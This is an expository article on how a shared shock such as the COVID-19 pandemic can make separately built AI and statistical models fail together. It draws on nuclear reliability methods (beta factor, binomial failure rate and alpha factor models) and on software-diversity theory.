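# Common-mode failure of independently built AI systems under one shared shock

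## What it means for separately built systems to fail together

A common-mode failure happens when one cause makes several systems fail in the same way. Engineers who design reactors and aircraft have long studied it because it defeats the usual defence against breakdown, which is to install a spare. A second pump adds little safety if the flood that stops the first one stops it too. The same concern now applies to AI. Hospitals, lenders and railways use models from different builders, but those builders all rely on past data, mostly from ordinary years. A shared shock is one event, such as a pandemic, a war or a market panic, that changes the conditions of many systems at about the same time. If it makes the old data a poor guide, independently built models could fail within the same few weeks.

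### Three models in the spring of 2020

When COVID-19 reached the US, 24 hospitals were using a program from the company Epic that scored patients for sepsis, the body's dangerous overreaction to an infection, and alerted staff when a score reached a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the university paused them less than four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker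 on average, but staff still had to deal with the higher volume.

*Econometric Analysis of Pandemic Disruption and Recovery Trajectory* (Ng, Mahmassani and Schofer, 2024) uses a statistical model fitted to US rail freight traffic from 2012 to 2019. For intermodal freight, which is mostly finished goods and manufacturing inputs, the model's twelve-month predictions were off by about 6 per cent on average before the pandemic. In April 2020, actual traffic was about 10 per cent below the projection. In the second half of the year, it was more than 15 per cent above, as consumers bought goods instead of experiences.

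The third model estimates how often US borrowers default on car loans. In *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, Fritsch and Prescott (2026) fitted it to data up to December 2019. It overstated defaults over 2020 and 2021 by about 25 per cent, even though they gave it the actual figures for unemployment and house prices. Unemployment had jumped, but government payments and lenders' leniency kept borrowers from defaulting.

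Only the sepsis model was in use in 2020. Researchers fitted the other two afterwards to measure what the pandemic had changed, and Ng and colleagues chose their type of model because it carries old trends forward. The three models therefore illustrate a mechanism but provide little evidence of how often systems in use failed.

### Why a good model goes wrong

Training such a model, which statisticians call fitting or estimation, means adjusting its parameters until its outputs match a record of past cases as closely as possible. Nothing guarantees that next year's cases will resemble that record. Builders check the model on cases they held back from training, but those cases usually come from the same years. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) describes a model that an international airline used to predict which customers would buy extras. Its performance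 fell from 75 per cent during training to 50 per cent in later testing. The developers had cross-validated it exhaustively, repeatedly splitting the record into a part for training and a part for checking, but the whole record predated the pandemic, so these checks could not test the model on customers' behaviour during it.

A model can fail when the data it receives in use differs from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. This shift has two main forms. The mix of inputs can change, as when a ward fills with patients who have a new virus. Or the relation between inputs and outcomes can change, so that the same facts about a borrower or a customer now point to a different result. In a Bank of England article, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) call the first form data drift and the second concept drift, and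 report that the pandemic brought both.

The freight study separates the two. Ng and colleagues gave one version of their model the actual figures for consumer spending in 2020 instead of estimates. That version reproduced the fall in April but predicted the recovery more than a month too early, possibly because labour shortages limited what the railways could carry. The model was wrong even with correct inputs because the link between spending and freight had changed.

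In car lending, the link between unemployment and default had weakened over a longer period. Fritsch and Prescott estimated from data up to 2006 that a rise of one percentage point in unemployment went with a 16 per cent higher relative risk of default among borrowers who were up to date. Just before the pandemic the figure was slightly under 10 per cent, and after 2020 it was about 3 per cent. Engelmann, writing in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, likewise reports that relations between credit risk and the economy that had been fairly steady for decades broke down, and that defaults were well below what credit models predicted. Brazilian credit data show a related change. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) finds that changes in who repaid made up a larger share of the shift after the pandemic began, and tentatively attributes this to longer payment terms and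 lower interest rates.

### Independent build and statistical independence

Any team that studied American lending before 2020 would have found that unemployment predicts default. Two teams could work in different cities and programming languages, without ever speaking, and still put that relation into their models. This is independent build, which means that the teams developed their models separately and without contact.

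Statistical independence is a fact about failures. Two systems fail independently if the failure of one leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged, and only then may an engineer multiply:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If two safety systems each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. But if the second has a one-in-ten chance of failing whenever the first fails, both will fail together once in ten thousand demands. That is a hundred times more often, even though neither system has become less reliable on its own.

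In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on backing up one program with another, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn against this multiplication. They write that early practitioners used "independent" mainly to mean that the teams did not communicate, and assumed they could reasonably expect independent failures as a result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs and found that their failures were not independent. A second system is still worth having. In the controlled experiments that Littlewood and colleagues review, combinations of programs were on average more reliable than single programs, but engineers have to measure the size of the improvement on the combination itself.

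### Four things that look alike

Joint failure is the broad term for several systems failing in the same period, whatever the reason. Narrower terms are used inconsistently. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found no standard definition in the nuclear industry, even though such failures contribute heavily to risk there. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, applies "common mode" to any failures that take the same form, even if their causes differ. *Dependent Failure Analysis*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, reserves it for failures that share both a cause and a form. The manual's narrower sense is more useful for AI because a single shock can make systems fail in different ways, and the form of failure affects both the harm and the remedy.

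Ten imaginary car lenders, each with its own default model, show how the cases differ.

| Kind of failure | What happens to the ten lenders | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Common-cause | A pandemic upsets all ten models, but some overstate defaults, some understate them and some crash on missing payroll data | Sturdier individual models |
| Common-mode | A pandemic makes all ten models overstate defaults, because all ten contain the old link with unemployment | Models that rest on different relations |
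| Cascading | One lender's faulty model leads it to dump repossessed cars; used-car prices fall, and the next lender's model goes wrong because of the new prices | A break in the chain |
| Outage of a shared supplier | All ten buy credit scores from one company, whose computers go down on an ordinary Tuesday | A second supplier |

A supplier's outage has a single cause, so strictly speaking it is a common-cause failure, and the defence manual lists supply failures among the causes of dependent failure. It is still worth treating separately, because an outage would stop even ten excellent and thoroughly different models, so it doesn't show what the models have in common.

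The sepsis alerts rose across a group of 24 hospitals that all ran the same Epic model. The rise is therefore evidence about monoculture, in which many users rely on the same model, data or supplier, rather than about separately built systems failing together. Bholat and colleagues warn that if several banks take the same model from one outside provider, they may all move in the same direction at once.

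Cascades need a path from one system to the next. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, give blackouts and chemical plant fires as examples, and treat the barriers against cascades separately from the barriers against common causes. The three models of 2020 had no such path between them, since a sepsis score does not depend on a freight forecast. In a larger crisis, a common cause and a cascade could occur together, as in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's scenario of correlated automation failure, where a shock disrupts a few automated systems and their failures then disrupt more.

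### Redundant systems and unrelated systems

How much a joint failure matters depends on what the systems were for. Redundant systems answer the same question and exist to check each other. Littlewood and colleagues' standard example is a nuclear plant with two protection channels, each with its own sensors and computer. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so the protection fails only if both fail on the same demand. In designs that compare outputs, two programs that produce different wrong answers can alert an operator by disagreeing, but if they produce the same wrong answer, the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Common-mode failure is therefore the worst case for any arrangement where one AI model reviews another's work.

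Unrelated systems do different jobs and have only the shock in common. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a hurricane that blocks roads and also affects telecommunication and power lines. The telephone network is not a backup for the roads, but losing both in the same week does more harm because each would have helped people cope with the loss of the other. The sepsis, freight and loan models are unrelated in this way. They answer different questions, so they cannot give the same wrong answer, and their outputs went wrong in different ways. The sepsis model produced a surge of alerts, the freight model a forecast that was too high and later too low, and the loan model too many predicted defaults. They look like a common-mode failure only under the more abstract description that each depended on patterns from before 2020, but a hospital manager or a bank supervisor has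 to cope with the outputs.

Redundant systems and systems that do different jobs call for different evidence. Experiments on separately written programs, and measurements of how often today's language models give the same wrong answer, concern redundant systems, because every program or model gets the same questions. They don't show how often a freight model and a sepsis model will fail in the same month. The best guide to that is the record of models in use during past pandemics, wars and panics, but it offers little evidence on whether a second model would have caught the first one's mistake. The probability theory of shared conditions applies to both kinds of system.

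### What a joint failure requires

A shared shock makes separately built systems fail together only if it reaches all of them, each is vulnerable to it, and none is repaired before the others fail.

The pandemic disrupted an unusually wide range of AI systems. It upset the hospital alerts and also programs that recommend products to online shoppers (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*). A market panic, by contrast, might wreck a trading model but leave a sepsis model untouched.

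A shared shock can change the conditions in which many systems operate without making them all fail. Lockdowns changed electricity use across the United States, and *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) finds that day-ahead demand forecasts became less accurate in New York and Florida. In California, however, the mean forecast error in early 2020 was considerably smaller than in the same months of 2019. In the August 2020 survey that Bholat and colleagues describe, about 35 per cent of banks reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. That is roughly eleven banks, since the survey covered 32 according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. Five months into the pandemic, the rest did not report such harm, though the survey did not establish how serious the damage was at the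 banks that did.

How much the failures overlap depends on how fast people notice and act. The period in which all the systems are down begins when the last one fails and ends when the first one is repaired, so one quick repair can end it. Michigan needed less than four weeks, because nurses who receive too many alerts notice the problem easily. It could pause the alerts safely only because it had a fallback (the person, rule or machine that takes over when a system fails), which was clinicians who could recognise sepsis themselves. Errors in a two-year forecast of defaults take much longer to show. When Fritsch and Prescott re-estimated their model with data up to June 2020, about two-thirds of the overstatement disappeared, but a lender would have had to wait for those data.

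Where errors add up, their direction matters as much as their timing. Suppose that n lenders each misjudge their losses by a typical amount σ, that their errors average zero, and that any two of them have an error correlation ρ, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 when the errors show no tendency to go together. The variance of the total error is then

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

If 100 lenders each have a typical error of $10 million and their errors are uncorrelated, the errors largely cancel and the typical total error is $100 million. With a correlation of 0.25 it is about $500 million, and with perfect correlation it is $1 billion, even though each lender is just as accurate as before. Real lenders erred in the same direction in 2020. *From one extreme to another*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes how credit models led banks to set aside too much for loan losses, and how the same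 models a year later produced figures that lenders judged too low.

Errors cancel only where one can make up for another. In late 2020, coal traffic on US railways was below the projection by Ng and colleagues and intermodal traffic was above it, so a forecast of total tonnage would have looked more accurate than the forecast for either type of traffic. But a railway short of container wagons could not have used idle coal wagons instead.

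## How one shock makes many failures likely at once

Suppose two separately built systems each fail in 1 per cent of quiet weeks and 60 per cent of pandemic weeks, and that their failures are independent within either kind of week. Across all weeks their failures are still correlated, because when the first system fails it is more likely to be a pandemic week, when the second is also likely to fail. Reliability engineers have modelled this effect since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear reactors, whose operators need to know how often a whole set of redundant pumps, valves or generators will fail. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how many units a shock disables.

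### The beta factor

The simplest model needs only one number besides the failure rate of a single unit. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, a comparison of methods for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credit it to the engineer Karl Fleming, who introduced it in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the share of a unit's failures that come from common causes:

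β = λc / λT

Here λT is the rate at which one unit fails for any reason, and λc is the rate at which it fails in common-cause events. The model treats every such event as total, so when a common cause strikes, all the units fail. If each unit fails with probability Q when operators need it, two redundant units both fail with probability

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The term βQ covers common causes, and the squared term covers two separate failures that coincide by chance. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the total is about 0.0006, six times what it would be if all failures were independent (0.0001). A third unit turns the square into a cube and lowers the total to about 0.0005, and adding more spares doesn't noticeably lower it further.

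Kelly and Hemphill attribute the model's popularity to how little input it needs. Where no data on joint failures exist, an expert has to guess one number instead of several. In their simulations, the model gave reasonable answers for sets of three units, but for larger sets it often put the probability of joint failure far too high. In one simulated set of five, its estimate of the chance that four particular units would fail together was about 47,000 times the true value.

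*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three language-model agents that answer the same request and a voting program that combines their answers. In its model, a shared cause makes all three agents fail at once, their other failures are independent, and the system fails when at least two agents fail. If the shared cause accounts for every failure of the best agent, the three together cannot be more reliable than that agent alone. The voting program can also fail, and adding agents does not make that less likely. The paper assumes a range of values for the fraction of failures due to the shared cause and does not measure it.

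*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a beta factor (β) of about 0.46 for language-model judges, assuming each judge errs 10 per cent of the time. The calculation uses an earlier finding that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. Engineers using IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems, expect a β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. The comparison is rough, because 0.46 is the highest value that fits the finding once the beta factor's assumptions are relaxed. The figure also describes the judges' everyday mistakes, not their behaviour in a crisis.

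### Shocks that spare some systems

Real shocks often spare some units. William Vesely of the NRC proposed a model that allows for this, and Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, worked out how to estimate its parameters from failure records. The binomial failure rate model has four:

- m is the number of systems.
- λ is the rate at which each system fails on its own.
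- μ is the rate at which shocks arrive.
- p is the probability that a shock makes any given system fail.

Once a shock arrives, the systems fail independently of each other, as if each tossed its own weighted coin. The rate of shocks that bring down exactly k systems is therefore

μ × C(m, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of m. For all m systems the expression shrinks to μpᵐ.

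According to Kelly and Hemphill, Atwood found that this model underestimated how often every unit failed, and so added a second kind of shock. A lethal shock makes all m systems fail with certainty. If lethal shocks arrive at a rate ω (omega), the rate at which everything fails becomes

μpᵐ + ω

Kelly and Hemphill simulated failures of five units, with more total failures than the simple binomial model would produce. Some of the estimates that left out lethal shocks were about a fifth of the true probability that all five would fail.

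For the ten imaginary car lenders in the previous section, a pandemic is a non-lethal shock if it disrupts each model for a separate reason, and a lethal one if it breaks a link all ten models share. The beta factor model is the special case in which every shock is lethal.

### Five systems and one shock

Suppose five AI systems each fail on their own with probability 0.01 a week. Under independence, all five fail in the same week with probability 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is about once in 190 million years. Now add a shock that arrives with probability 0.001 a week, roughly once in 19 years, and makes each system fail with probability 0.6. The probability that all five fail becomes

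0.001 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁵

or about once in 250 years. That is nearly 800,000 times as often as under independence.

If the shock instead makes all five systems fail together 60 per cent of the time and otherwise has no effect, the probability that all five fail is 0.001 × 0.6, or 6 × 10⁻⁴. Each system is still as likely to fail as before. The table also gives the probability that three or more fail. The rows with a shock exclude ordinary failures, which would raise the figures slightly.

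| What can make the systems fail | All five fail in a given week | Roughly once in | Three or more fail in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate failures only | 10⁻¹⁰ | 190 million years | 10⁻⁵ |
| Shock that fails each system with probability 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 years | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shock that fails each system with probability 0.3 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7,900 years | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shock that fails all five together 60% of the time | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 32 years | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
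| Shock that fails all five together 30% of the time | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 years | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The possibility of a shock raises a single system's weekly failure probability only from 1 per cent to about 1.06 per cent, so someone watching one system would hardly notice it. But if four systems have already failed in a week, a shock is almost certainly under way, and the fifth system's failure probability is about 60 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Multiplying the systems' separate failure probabilities is therefore most misleading when estimating the chance of losing every system, which is the event that matters most.

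In this example, about 6 per cent of each system's failures come from the shock, so β is about 0.06. The beta factor model would give roughly 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the loss of all five systems under either kind of shock. That is right for the lethal shock but nearly eight times too high for the non-lethal one.

### What diversity can and cannot change

Building the five systems differently does not make pandemics rarer, so μ does not change. Making each system more dependable in normal times does not help either. If engineers cut the ordinary failure probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance of five coincidental failures drops by a factor of 100,000, but the shock still brings down all five about once every 250 years.

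Diversity can lower p, if some designs cope better with the shock. It can also stop the systems from all failing or all surviving together once the shock arrives, which turns a lethal shock into a non-lethal one. In the example, this second effect alone makes the failure of all five systems about eight times rarer, even though no single system has improved.

Under a non-lethal shock, halving p from 0.6 to 0.3 makes the loss of all five systems 32 times less likely, because the reduction multiplies across the five, whereas halving the chance of a lethal shock only halves the chance of losing all five to one. Adding systems also helps only when the shock is non-lethal. With p = 0.6, each new system multiplies the probability of total failure by 0.6, so going from five systems to ten reduces it to about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

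These gains apply to redundant systems, where one survivor is enough. If trouble starts when three of the five fail, as in a majority vote, halving p makes trouble only about four times rarer. By that measure, the non-lethal shock with p = 0.6 is slightly worse than the lethal one, because it brings down at least three systems 68 per cent of the time. When systems do different jobs, the number of failures is often what matters. A shock brings down three of the five on average in both cases, so diversity that leaves p unchanged spreads failures more evenly across shocks without reducing the average number of failures.

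This assumes that every shock is equally severe. Suppose instead that half the shocks are mild, with p = 0.3, and half are severe, with p = 0.9. The average is still 0.6, but all five systems now fail with probability 3 × 10⁻⁴, almost four times the earlier figure, because nearly all the total failures come from the severe shocks. The shock that is lethal 60 per cent of the time is the extreme case, with p equal to 1 in some shocks and 0 in the others. The difficulty function, which gives the probability of error for each input, has the same effect on separately written programs because it is low for some inputs and high for others.

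Varying severity also makes it risky to infer how often a large group fails together from how often pairs do. A lethal shock with probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ a week would make any two of the five systems fail together about as often as the non-lethal shock with p = 0.6 does, but it would make all five fail together more than four times as often. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average error correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them are wrong. In Chen's test, 67 language models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts. Chen attributes the excess to a set of questions that every model gets wrong. These questions are analogous to lethal shocks, but they are hard in normal conditions, so their frequency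 is of little use for estimating p in a pandemic.

### What the records of US reactors contain

To use any of these models, engineers need counts of past failures. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of them for the NRC, and most analysts turn it into probabilities with the alpha factor model, which replaces the single β with one number for each size of failure. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, presented at the PSAM conference on risk assessment in July 2026, define it for a group of m redundant components as

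αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause. The alpha factor αₖ is therefore the share of failure events that take down k components.

Suppose sets of three pumps have had 100 failure events, of which 96 hit one pump, three hit two pumps and one hit all three. Then α₁ is 0.96, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.01. The beta factor is instead a fraction of failed pumps. Nine of the 105 failed pumps were part of a joint failure, so β is about 0.086. The beta factor model assumes that every joint failure hits all three pumps, so it would predict three such failures, but only one occurred.

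Ma and colleagues count 405 common-cause events at US reactors from 1997 to 2020. Only 69 (17 per cent) were complete failures, in which every component in a group failed. Most of the shared causes in this record therefore behaved like non-lethal shocks, even though the components in a group are usually of the same make and maintained in the same way. However, many of the groups are small, so a complete failure may mean the loss of just two pumps.

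The share of failures that spread depends strongly on the cause. Smoke, for example, reaches every pump in a room, while a worn bearing usually stops only one. Ma and colleagues report alpha factors for five groups of causes: faults inside the component, design, environment, human action and everything else. They first compare priors, the starting estimates that analysts adjust with data on a particular kind of equipment. The priors for environmental causes, which include fire, smoke, extreme temperatures and debris, are two to three times the generic ones. Those for design errors are 40 to 80 per cent higher than the generic priors, and those for faults inside the component are about 50 per cent lower.

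When motor-driven pumps fail to start, about one failure event in 93 involves both pumps of a pair (an overall two-component alpha factor of 0.0107). For failures with environmental causes, the rate is about one in 29 (an alpha factor of 0.0347). After analysts add the data for each kind of equipment, the environmental factors range from no higher than the generic ones to 16 times as high.

The narrower category "extreme environmental stress" is the closest match to a shared shock. It covers temporary conditions that put more load on equipment than its designers expected. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), of the power industry's research institute EPRI and the reactor builder Westinghouse, put its two-component alpha factor at 0.219, about ten times the average for all causes. Even so, roughly four in five failure events in this category disabled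 only one component of the pair.

Assigning a cause to a failure involves judgement. Wishart and colleagues repeat an NRC example of a pump that failed because of humidity. Maintenance staff had left its control cabinet badly sealed, and a steam leak later filled the room with damp air. The database has room for only one cause, so whoever records the failure must choose between the leak and the bad seal. The same distinction matters for AI. A pandemic corresponds to the steam leak, and a model's dependence on data from ordinary years corresponds to the bad seal. Of these two causes, builders can address only the model's dependence on that data.

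Dividing the events by cause also leaves few in each group. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. One in 20 has an error factor above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would treat any estimate with an error factor above 20 as undetermined. The tenfold figure for extreme stress is better evidence that such shocks spread failures than of how much they spread them.

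### From pumps to AI systems

The alpha factor model's equations carry over to AI more easily than its numbers. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh describe the model as relying on an empirical ratio between independent failures and common-cause failures. Using that ratio in another setting assumes that it will be the same there, but it varies even between components within a reactor. Ma and colleagues report that the priors for strainers, which keep debris out of pipes, are two to three times the generic priors, while those for pumps are 40 to 70 per cent lower than the generic ones.

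The standard models rely on pumps in a group being nominally identical. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, place the binomial failure rate and lethal-shock models in a single mathematical family whose components are exchangeable, which means that swapping any two leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A sepsis model and a freight model are not exchangeable, and neither are two language models of different quality. If the five systems in the example had failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the average would still be 0.6, but a shock would bring down all five only about half as often. A single p leaves out this effect, as well as the opposite effect of differences between shocks, which make total failure more common.

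Software is a new subject even for the nuclear database. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating records could yield common-cause estimates for digital control systems, but Ma and colleagues had no results to report by July 2026. The existing estimates cover only components within the same reactor unit. Many analysts believe that links between equipment in different units are weaker, and the laboratory plans to study them. AI systems built and run by separate companies are more like equipment in different units than equipment in the same unit.

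The most serious gap is the lack of shocks to learn from. Common-cause events at US reactors fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues warn that estimates will become steadily harder to make. For AI, a shock that occurs once in 19 years would provide one or two observations in a working lifetime, and the absence of simultaneous failures in the meantime is weak evidence of safety. In one of Kelly and Hemphill's simulations, three units experienced an average of about ten non-lethal shocks, and each shock had a one-in-ten chance of causing any given unit to fail. In 762 of 1,000 simulated histories, none of those shocks caused two units to fail at once.

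Incomplete records can also make shocks look worse than they are. Atwood points out that a simple estimate of p tends to be too high because it counts only shocks that made at least two components fail. Shocks that do no damage go unrecorded, and those that stop one component look like ordinary breakdowns. Atwood gives the example of dirt in a valve, which could be an isolated fault or a common cause that happened to catch only one valve. The same doubt arises when one company's model fails during a pandemic and its competitors report nothing. A common cause can also be mistaken for many separate faults. After 96 control rods at a reactor failed to insert fully, the report suggested that oil had leaked past 96 separate seals. Atwood did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed an unrecognised common cause.

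The models also assume that failure rates stay constant and, in Atwood's version, that staff find and repair every failure immediately. Neither assumption suits AI well. Builders replace AI systems often, so a failure record soon describes systems no longer in use. Some errors, like those in the loan forecasts, also take a long time to show up.

In the nuclear debate, Wishart and colleagues make a proposal that avoids part of the problem. They argue that analysts should model failures under extreme stress as consequences of the particular event, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake, rather than as random events with a yearly rate. For AI, this means asking how likely systems are to fail together if a pandemic comes, regardless of how often pandemics come. In the five-system example, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, for the non-lethal shock and 60 per cent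 for the lethal one, though both outcomes look remote in the weekly figures.

The answer still depends on p. In the Bank of England's 2020 survey, 35 per cent of banks reported that the pandemic had harmed their models. That figure is a rough estimate of p, and it fits a non-lethal shock much better than a lethal one. If p is 0.35, all of a given five systems would be harmed in about one such shock in 190. But a model can be harmed without failing, and we can't tell from a single pandemic how much p varies from one shock to the next.

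## Why independent builders make the same mistakes

Engineers' models of common-cause failure start from p, the chance that a shock disables any one system. They don't explain why systems from independent builders should fail on the same occasions. Pumps often fail together for a physical reason, such as smoke in a shared room. Even without a shared location, two programs' failures are correlated simply because the programs have to handle the same cases and some cases are harder than others.

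### The effect of uneven difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that back each other up. They imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a program for the same task. The difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on input x. Building two programs independently means drawing two programmers at random from this population, with the first draw having no influence on the second.

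Take one particular input x. The first program fails on it with probability θ(x), and so does the second. Because the draws are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure on the next input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. An engineer who multiplies the two failure probabilities gets (E[θ])². The variance is never negative, so the probability of joint failure is at least as high as this product. The two are equal only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

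Hard inputs play the same role here as pandemic weeks did in the previous section. Once the first program has failed, the input is more likely to be a hard one, and the second program fails with probability

E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs can greatly underestimate how often both fail. Littlewood and colleagues work through a made-up case with five possible inputs and four possible programs. No program fails on the most common input, which occurs 99 per cent of the time, but between 10 and 70 per cent of programs fail on each of the others. A program chosen at random fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplication gives a probability of 0.00003 that two programs both fail, but the true figure is 0.0037, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures.

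Highly reliable programs can still fail together far more often than they would by chance. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no input causes more than 10 per cent of programs to fail, and the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote of five programs fails about a hundred times less often than one program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

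The derivation does not depend on people writing the programs. For AI, the population consists of the models that builders would produce with the data and methods they have, so difficulty depends on the builders as well as on the input. For example, a patient with a new virus may pose no special problem for an experienced nurse but cause every model trained on older records to fail. The theorem also assumes that the draws are separate, which is a favourable case. Builders who copy each other's methods or buy the same data could do worse.

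### When hard cases arrive together

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently and that their mix never changes. A shared shock breaks both assumptions, but the formula still holds for any particular mix, so it can show what happens when the mix changes.

Suppose two systems each fail on 1 per cent of easy inputs and 50 per cent of hard ones. Hard inputs make up 1 per cent of the total in normal times and 60 per cent during a shock.

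| | Normal times | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| One system fails | 0.0149 | 0.304 |
| Both fail, if failures were independent | 0.00022 | 0.092 |
| Both fail, with the difficulty given | 0.0026 | 0.150 |
| The second fails once the first has failed | 17% | 49% |

In normal times, joint failure is 11.7 times as likely as it would be if the systems failed independently. During the shock, that ratio falls to 1.6, but joint failure happens 58 times as often as in normal times. Most of this increase comes from each system's own failure rate rising from 1.5 per cent to 30 per cent.

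The error correlation between the two systems rises during the shock, from 0.16 to 0.27, even though the ratio falls. The ratio falls because the two systems can't fail together more often than either one fails, which limits it to 67 in normal times and 3.3 during the shock. If every input became hard, the systems would fail together on a quarter of all inputs, but someone who tested only for independence would find nothing wrong because the failures would be exactly independent.

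The problem is worse because the shock concentrates joint failures in time. An organisation that handles 1,000 cases a day would see about three joint failures on a normal day and 150 on a shock day. Staff who can catch three bad decisions a day may be unable to catch 150. Yet if shock days make up 1 per cent of a long record, the average joint failure rate rises only from 0.0026 to 0.0041.

A majority vote doesn't help on the hard inputs in this example because their difficulty is exactly 0.5, and at that level three voting systems are wrong as often as one. Eckhardt and Lee show that voting improves average reliability if difficulty stays below 0.5 on every input. A vote among three systems would cut the failure rate from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent in normal times, but only from 30.4 to 30.0 per cent during the shock. If the hard inputs had a difficulty of 0.6 instead, voting would raise the failure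 rate during the shock from 36 to 39 per cent, and more voters would raise it further.

So far only the mix of inputs has changed, but individual inputs can also become harder. In another hypothetical case, Eckhardt and Lee make hard inputs more common and raise the greatest difficulty from 5 to 15 per cent. The average program then fails 11 times as often, and the number of voting programs needed to stay below one failure in a billion rises from nine to 21.

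The most damaging change reverses the right answer, as when government payments kept unemployed borrowers from defaulting. On a yes-or-no question, a reversal turns a difficulty of θ into 1 − θ. If 99 per cent of models used to get an input right, 99 per cent now get it wrong, so models become most likely to fail together on the inputs where they used to agree most reliably. Suppose this happens to a tenth of all inputs, all of them previously easy, and the rest stay as they were. Each of two systems then fails about 11 per cent of the time, and both fail together about 10 per cent of the time, so comparing their outputs would rarely expose the error.

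### Builders who find different cases hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to builders who use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and a system built by each fails on the same input with probability

E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, Cov is negative, and the two systems fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

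Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They cite two sets of experimental data for which Littlewood and Miller calculated it. It was positive for student-written programs and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. But even without a negative covariance, if two methods produce equally reliable systems that differ in what they tend to get wrong, a pair with one system from each method is on average more reliable than the same-method theory predicts.

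In the example of easy and hard inputs, the choice of the second system matters a great deal once the mix changes. Every row below uses the same first system.

| Second system | Both fail, normal times | Both fail, shock |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 1% of easy and 50% of hard inputs, like the first | 0.0026 | 0.150 |
| Fails on 5% of all inputs, easy or hard | 0.0007 | 0.015 |
| Fails on 50% of easy and 1% of hard inputs | 0.005 | 0.005 |

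The system that fails on 5 per cent of every kind of case has about three times the error rate of the first in normal times. It is still the better partner because its failure rate never varies, so the covariance is zero and the two systems fail independently whatever the mix of cases.

The last system is wrong on almost half of all normal inputs, and in normal times it is a worse backup than a second system of the first kind. But during the shock, the pair that includes it is 30 times less likely to fail together than the pair of similar systems. The numbers are invented and the last system is extreme, but they illustrate a problem with choosing a backup by its record. A buyer who compares candidates on data from normal years will favour those that do well on common, easy cases, and those may all have the same weakness.

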